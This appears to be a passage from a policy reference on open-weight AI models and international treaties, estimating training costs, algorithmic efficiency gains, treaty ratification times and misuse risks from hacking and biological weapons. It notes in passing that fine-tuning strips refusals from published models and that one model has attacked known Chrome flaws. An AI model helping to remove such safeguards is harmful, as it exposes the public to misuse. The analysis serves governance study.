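At the regional summit in Shenzhen on the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. The Wire China has suggested starting modestly with a technical working group from both countries, which would discuss open-weight models and gradually write shared standards for the riskiest ones. This would not need a treaty or a global regulator.

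### Whether other publishers would fill the gap

Perhaps a dozen companies publish the weights of models near the frontier, and most are in China, where officials know who they are and can give them orders. If the Chinese government made approval for open releases slow instead of automatic, the next generation of strong open models would probably arrive later.

Chinese companies could not easily escape Beijing's control by moving abroad. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk interprets the registration rule on foreign ownership as a way to handle such cases under export law in the future.

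If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, publishers elsewhere could take over. The American companies Meta and Reflection AI publish weights or plan to, and Shivam describes a coalition organised by Nvidia to develop open frontier models. Its members include the French company Mistral and the Indian company Sarvam. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help, because companies that run open models buy chips. A Chinese withdrawal would also leave more customers for a replacement.

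The cost of computing would not deter many of them. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of that size takes:

(2 × 10^25) / (1.8 × 10^18) ≈ 11 million hours

At $2 an hour, this comes to about $22 million. A competitive model costs much more because developers also need staff, data and many experiments, but a large company or a rich sponsor could pay for it. So if China acted alone, the objection would be largely right, and the gain would be the time the replacements needed to catch up, which nobody has measured.

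Replacement would be harder if the United States acted as well, because most of the likely substitutes are American or depend on Nvidia's chips. A developer would need about 4,600 H100s to finish the same run in 100 days, and the United States already controls where many such chips go. The regulation of 16 November requires a licence for chips in any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that would give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia, with an exception for American companies that report what they do.

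US export controls on chips are meant to keep them from China and don't stop a French or Indian company from publishing a model. They do show that Washington could pressure many potential publishers by restricting their access to chips. China could supply some of these publishers with its own chips, but it is short of computing power itself. Better training methods would also weaken this pressure each year.

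For now, neither the US nor China seems inclined to halt the release of open-weight models. The US AI Action Plan strongly endorses open models, and China relies on them for industrial growth and influence abroad. Even a joint halt would leave GLM-5.3 and every other published model in circulation, so it would mainly give defenders more time before the next jump in ability.

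## How much diffusion puts a capability beyond a treaty

A halt to open releases would gain governments time. How much depends on the other ways in which people outside a treaty could get the same capability. The simple model below, which is this reference's own, puts rough figures on that time. It counts a capability as beyond a treaty's reach once outsiders can both acquire it and run it on hardware that the parties do not monitor. Outsiders here are any people or groups the parties do not inspect. They can acquire a capability in three ways:

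- Someone publishes weights that already have it.
- Someone adds it to a published model by fine-tuning.
- Someone trains a new model with it outside monitored sites.

Outsiders need only the quickest of these routes, but they also need hardware that can run the result. If T stands for the time until outsiders can take each step, then:

T(beyond reach) = the later of T(run) and the earliest of T(publish), T(fine-tune) and T(train)

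At present, non-state actors gain a capability soonest when developers publish the weights of a model that has it. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about four to seven months, while the calculations below mostly give one to eleven years before non-state actors could train a comparable model themselves. The cost of training therefore matters only after governments have stopped developers from publishing weights.

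Fine-tuning adds little delay, because it can take thousands of times less computation than the MIRI draft allows. An attacker can begin once a strong enough model has been published and they have suitable training material. This can happen before anyone publishes a model that already has the capability.

The hardware condition is also easy to meet for many models. GLM-5.3 Flash needs only an eighth of the memory at which MIRI's amended draft would require registration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and changes in pricing, and part comes from developers spending more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. By one estimate the paper cites, making a model ten times cheaper to run this way takes ten to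 a hundred times more training. A group that can barely train the large model can't afford that, but a rich company can, and it can then publish the small model.

### Bringing a treaty into force

Suppose governments begin work on a treaty on the day a closed model reaches a dangerous level. The treaty has to take effect before an open-weight model gets there, or people will already have the capability on their disks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to get from signature to force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 51. Some treaties with fewer essential parties were much faster. The last two columns show when governments would have had to sign, counting from the day the closed model appeared:

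| Treaty | Signature | In force | Months | Deadline if the lag is 4 months | Deadline if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 2 | 2 months after | 5 months after |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 | 2 months before | 1 month after |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 | 16 months before | 13 months before |
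| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51 | 47 months before | 44 months before |

Some treaties take effect faster than others mostly because of the conditions negotiators wrote into them. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, followed by a 180-day wait. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. An agreement that began with the United States and China, as MIRI proposes, could plausibly take effect as quickly as the INF Treaty did.

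A treaty begun on the day of the breakthrough would take even longer than that comparison suggests, because governments have to negotiate before they can sign. Formal talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981, six years before the treaty was signed. After entry into force, the MIRI draft gives the parties another 120 days to bring their chips into monitored facilities, which alone would use up a four-month lag.

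Delay also gives inspectors more to monitor. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the world's installed computing power doubles every six months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in the 20 months that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. The paper also models AI that speeds up AI research, using a capability scale that ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. If progress accelerates like that, governments that wait for a clear warning may have a few months left to act.

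Governments can act faster than ratification allows. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worked almost at once. States could also sign a general agreement early and let its technical body adjust the limits later, which the MIRI draft permits. A new limit would then need a decision by an existing agency instead of another round of ratifications.

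### How long training stays out of reach

If governments did stop the publication of dangerous weights, outsiders would have to train a model themselves. Suppose that a capability takes C FLOP to train today and that outsiders can muster M FLOP. Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed by a factor of g each year, so after t years the capability costs C divided by g^t. Outsiders can afford it when that equals M:

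C / g^t = M, so t = ln(C/M) / ln(g)

For C, take 10^26 FLOP. California's law on frontier AI applies above that amount, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites, is 6.6 × 10^25. For M, take 10^24. This is about twice what Covenant-72B took, and sixteen H100s, the most that an owner could keep unregistered under the MIRI draft, would reach it in two years. If g is 3:

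t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A more generous figure for M comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a network the size of Folding@home. Dividing that by six to account for the losses of decentralized training gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain, g | Years if M is 10^24 | Years if M is 3.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
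| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The rate of 1.5 is an assumption about a world that restricts AI research. Rahman chose it for his study of distributed training after corresponding with the MIRI drafters. Their draft aims to stop algorithmic progress, but he thought a slowdown was more realistic.

These times show when outsiders could afford to start. A group with only sixteen H100s would then need two years to finish, for a total of 6.2 years rather than 4.2. But M will also change over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If outsiders' budgets stay the same and g is 3, the combined rate is 3.9-fold a year, which cuts the 4.2 years to 3.4. In Rahman's restricted world, hardware improves by 6% a year and spending grows by 3%, which cuts 11.4 years to 9.3.

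Efficiency gains also weaken hardware registration rules. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. If g is 3, a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years (ln 16 / ln 3), or in about seven years if g is 1.5.

### Estimates of the efficiency gain

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round up to 3. The study covered only pretraining, so it missed later gains from methods such as training models to reason at length.

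Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and then separated the effect of computation from the effect of better methods in two steps. Within families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe, the score rose by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. Among the most capable models, the score also rose by 0.297 a year for reasons that computation did not explain. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly gain in the same logarithmic units:

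g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate depends heavily on three families of Llama models. With Llama 2 alone, g is 4, and with Llama 3.1 alone, it is 20. When the researchers tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got a g of 9.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from MIRI. It measures how quickly the computation needed for an existing level of performance falls, which is the rate that matters for diffusion. For each of several levels on a benchmark index, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far. The median line fell 16-fold a year and a weighted average fell nearly 60-fold, but individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A critic objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated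 the result. Without them the average was still 44-fold and the median still 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks. Both sides thought a fall of about 13-fold over the following year quite likely.

Part of that speed comes from distillation, which makes a good small model cheap to train once a better one exists. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. A treaty that kept the best models closed and guarded access to them would leave outsiders without those models to distill, so they might progress more slowly than these figures suggest.

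| Estimate | g | Range given | Years for a hundredfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 4.7 (7.9 to 2.5) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 (never to 1.2) |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 (6.6 to 1.2) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.5 (6.6 to 0.9) |

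The third row is a personal best guess from an Epoch AI newsletter, whose author surveyed the other estimates and called the evidence shoddy. He accepts that a statistical criticism by Parker Whitfill could mean the true rate is up to nine times slower than his own earlier estimate. If a rate of 3 were slowed that much, 4.2 years would become 38. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists lower figures, including about 3 for open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

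Small groups may also benefit less than large companies from algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than tenfold, while Ho's study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that save more computation at larger scales. The main one was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage in these experiments grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

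If this is right, a cap on large training runs would slow progress, because developers would lose the gains that appear only at scale. Epoch AI uses the same results to calculate a 2.23-fold yearly gain at 10^23 FLOP, which would lengthen the time needed for the hundredfold fall to 5.7 years. But the largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth as much. Epoch AI also thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data. A cap on computation would do less to stop improvements in data.

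### Which number matters most

The efficiency gain, g, has the largest effect on the result. A tenfold error in C changes the 4.2-year estimate by 2.1 years in either direction. Changing M from Covenant-72B's total to the Folding@home figure reduces the estimate from 4.9 years to 3.1. Raising g from 2 to 50, the range Epoch AI gives, reduces it from 6.6 years to 1.2, while Rahman's assumption of 1.5 gives 11.4 years. A lower g also magnifies errors in the other inputs. With g at 1.5, a tenfold error in C or M changes the estimate by 5.7 years.

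C is the hardest to check in advance. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes serious capabilities from 10^25 FLOP, and California's law starts at 10^26. On the assumptions above, outsiders would reach those levels in 2.1 and 4.2 years. They would reach a capability that needed 10^28 FLOP in 8.4 years.

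M depends on enforcement as much as on technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and which the US Justice Department has since broken up. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 5,100 H100s, which together could perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven and a half months at the speed the MIRI drafters assume. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, and a site with 5,000 of them would be hard to hide. But if the buyers had pooled them, the chips from this one operation would have cut the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP from years to months. An M of 10^24 holds only while inspectors can find clusters of that size.

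### Signs that a treaty has lost its reach

For a treaty meant to stop new frontier systems, each condition corresponds to something that governments could watch for:

| Route | Sign that the treaty has failed | Value in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A published model can do much of AI research by itself | No open-weight model is known to do this |
| Fine-tuning | Up to 10^23 FLOP of extra training takes a published model past the best closed ones | OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss came nowhere near this; newer models lack a comparable public test |
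| Training | An unmonitored run matches a frontier run | The largest decentralized run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of a frontier run |
| Running | Sixteen H100s can run enough copies to speed up research noticeably | Nobody has published a measurement |

Of the activities in the table, training is the easiest for governments to monitor, because decentralized projects usually announce their runs. Governments should compare these runs with the computation needed for a given capability that year, since a run of constant size produces a more capable model each year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that if the gap between cheap and expensive models shrinks, regulators may need the cooperation of many more actors, or controls built into hardware. For now, the thousandfold gap keeps a treaty on frontier models feasible. The row on running models is the weakest, because a treaty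 could stop being effective there before anyone noticed.

A misuse treaty needs a separate line for each kind of harm:

| Condition | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A published model reaches the forbidden level | Yes for attacks built from published Firefox fixes; not reliably for taking over a whole simulated network | Unknown; a trial with models from mid-2025 found no clear help for novices |
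| Fine-tuning removes the obstacles | Yes, for refusals | Yes for refusals; filtered knowledge is harder to restore |
| Outsiders can train an equivalent model | They don't need to while weights are public | Unknown, because nobody knows the computation required |
| The model runs on unregistered hardware | Yes; GLM-5.3 Flash has attacked known flaws in Chrome | Yes for many published models, if they have the capability |

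Hacking at the level of GLM-5.3 is therefore already beyond a treaty, and the next level up may soon be too. Closed models made their big jump in April 2026, and open models trailing by seven months would match it in November. On one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on Chrome, GLM-5.3 had already come close to Mythos Preview. A treaty that governments started negotiating now could not take effect before open models matched the closed models of April, unless the recent lag turns out to be a poor guide.

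The parties would have to set the forbidden level in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes measuring the "marginal" risk that each release adds. This measure is a poor warning sign because it is lowest when the capability has already spread.

### Restricting research to gain more time

MIRI concludes from the fall in training costs that governments must act early and restrict research. On the figures above, cutting g from 3 to 1.5 would gain about seven years if outsiders can muster 10^24 FLOP, and about five if they can muster the Folding@home figure. At today's assumed rate, a tenfold higher C or a tenfold lower M would each gain at most 2.1 years.

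MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, though, and a rate of 1.5 would not provide one if the dangerous run takes 10^26 FLOP. To keep a hundredfold gap open for 30 years, g would have to stay below:

100^(1/30) ≈ 1.17

Yearly progress of 17% is about a third of what Rahman assumed for a world under MIRI's restrictions. The halt would last longer if superintelligence needs far more computation than today's models. If it needs 10^28 FLOP and progress is 50% a year, the halt would last almost 23 years.

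Sudden discoveries would also shorten the time the parties have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold. At a rate of 3, such a discovery would shorten that time by 1.8 years. At 1.5 it would shorten it by 4.9 years, because the parties would have expected the same reduction to take longer. A restriction on research would make such discoveries rarer but more damaging. The drafters also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which might need far less computation and which the formula cannot account for.

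The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates support the drafters' case for a global agreement, and the frontier table above suggests that there is still time for one. However, a global agreement would do nothing about hacking tools that people can already download.

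### Denying access to malicious actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a narrower form of prevention, in which states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction. States would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards on the models people can use.

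Chip tracking would lower M, and protecting weights would close off one way for outsiders to get a model before anyone publishes an equivalent. These measures are most useful when every model with the capability is closed. If another developer publishes an equal model seven months later, good security at the first company has delayed access by seven months. The plan therefore works only if every company that can reach the dangerous level keeps its weights private, including the Chinese companies that now publish most of the best open-weight models. Safeguards help only on models that are available solely through a service.

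The comparison with weapons materials also fits chips better than weights, because police can take chips out of use by seizing them.

### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse because the cost of matching any given capability falls too fast for governments to keep it scarce. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread an adaptation buffer, and thinks society should use it to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts such preparations by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. For biological weapons, for instance, companies that make DNA could screen orders, hospitals could stock protective equipment, and governments could prepare to produce vaccines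 quickly.

Four to seven months is a short buffer. Firefox's developers could fix the flaw Epoch AI reported, but a hospital with old equipment may not install such fixes for years, if they exist at all. Building new vaccine plants or passing a screening law for DNA orders would also take longer than seven months. If defences take two years to build, the buffer is long enough only when something prevents publication, and in that case Toner and the supporters of treaties disagree less than they seem to. With publication stopped and g at 3, the buffer would be three to four years.

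Scher and colleagues reject adaptation as the main plan. They expect some technologies to favour the attacker permanently, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may first have a period when they can use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet strengthened. This argument is much stronger for pathogens than for ordinary hacking. For hacking at GLM-5.3's level, adaptation is the only one of these strategies still available, because no treaty can restore the buffer.

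### Keeping models open

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models may move risk out of sight, because people who lose legal access turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools. The restrictions would also fall hardest on countries that can't train their own models. He wants governments to keep weights widely available and put the controls into chips instead. A chip could, for example, prove cryptographically what kind of work it had done, and chips without such proof would be limited in how much they could compute. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee this.

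His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it gives much less support to the claim that evasion makes the world more dangerous. Besides the smuggling case, he cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. An employee using a forbidden chatbot is a different problem from a criminal using an unrestricted model. Settling the matter would require comparing the harm from open models with the harm there would be if only closed models existed, and Casper and colleagues say the size of this difference is still unclear.

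Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that if the United States alone stopped its developers from publishing weights, users around the world would build on Chinese models instead. Alibaba's Qwen family already has more than 200,000 derivatives. This is a good argument against an American ban, but a weak one against a joint rule that also bound Chinese developers.

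Controls in chips would address the ability to run a model, which the other strategies mostly neglect, but they can't help soon. Rahman notes that the mechanisms don't exist on current hardware and that owners can't add them to chips that lack the right firmware. Gomes accepts that older hardware is a problem. GLM-5.3 Flash fits on three existing H100s, so attackers could keep using it as long as those chips worked.

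Gomes's point about poorer countries matters more for whether a treaty can work. He cites Epoch AI figures that put roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Two governments could therefore control most of the hardware that a frontier treaty has to cover. A misuse treaty needs far more members, because anyone can host model weights from almost any country. Many of the governments it would need have few AI chips and rely on open models, and they would have to give up the next generation of those models under the treaty.
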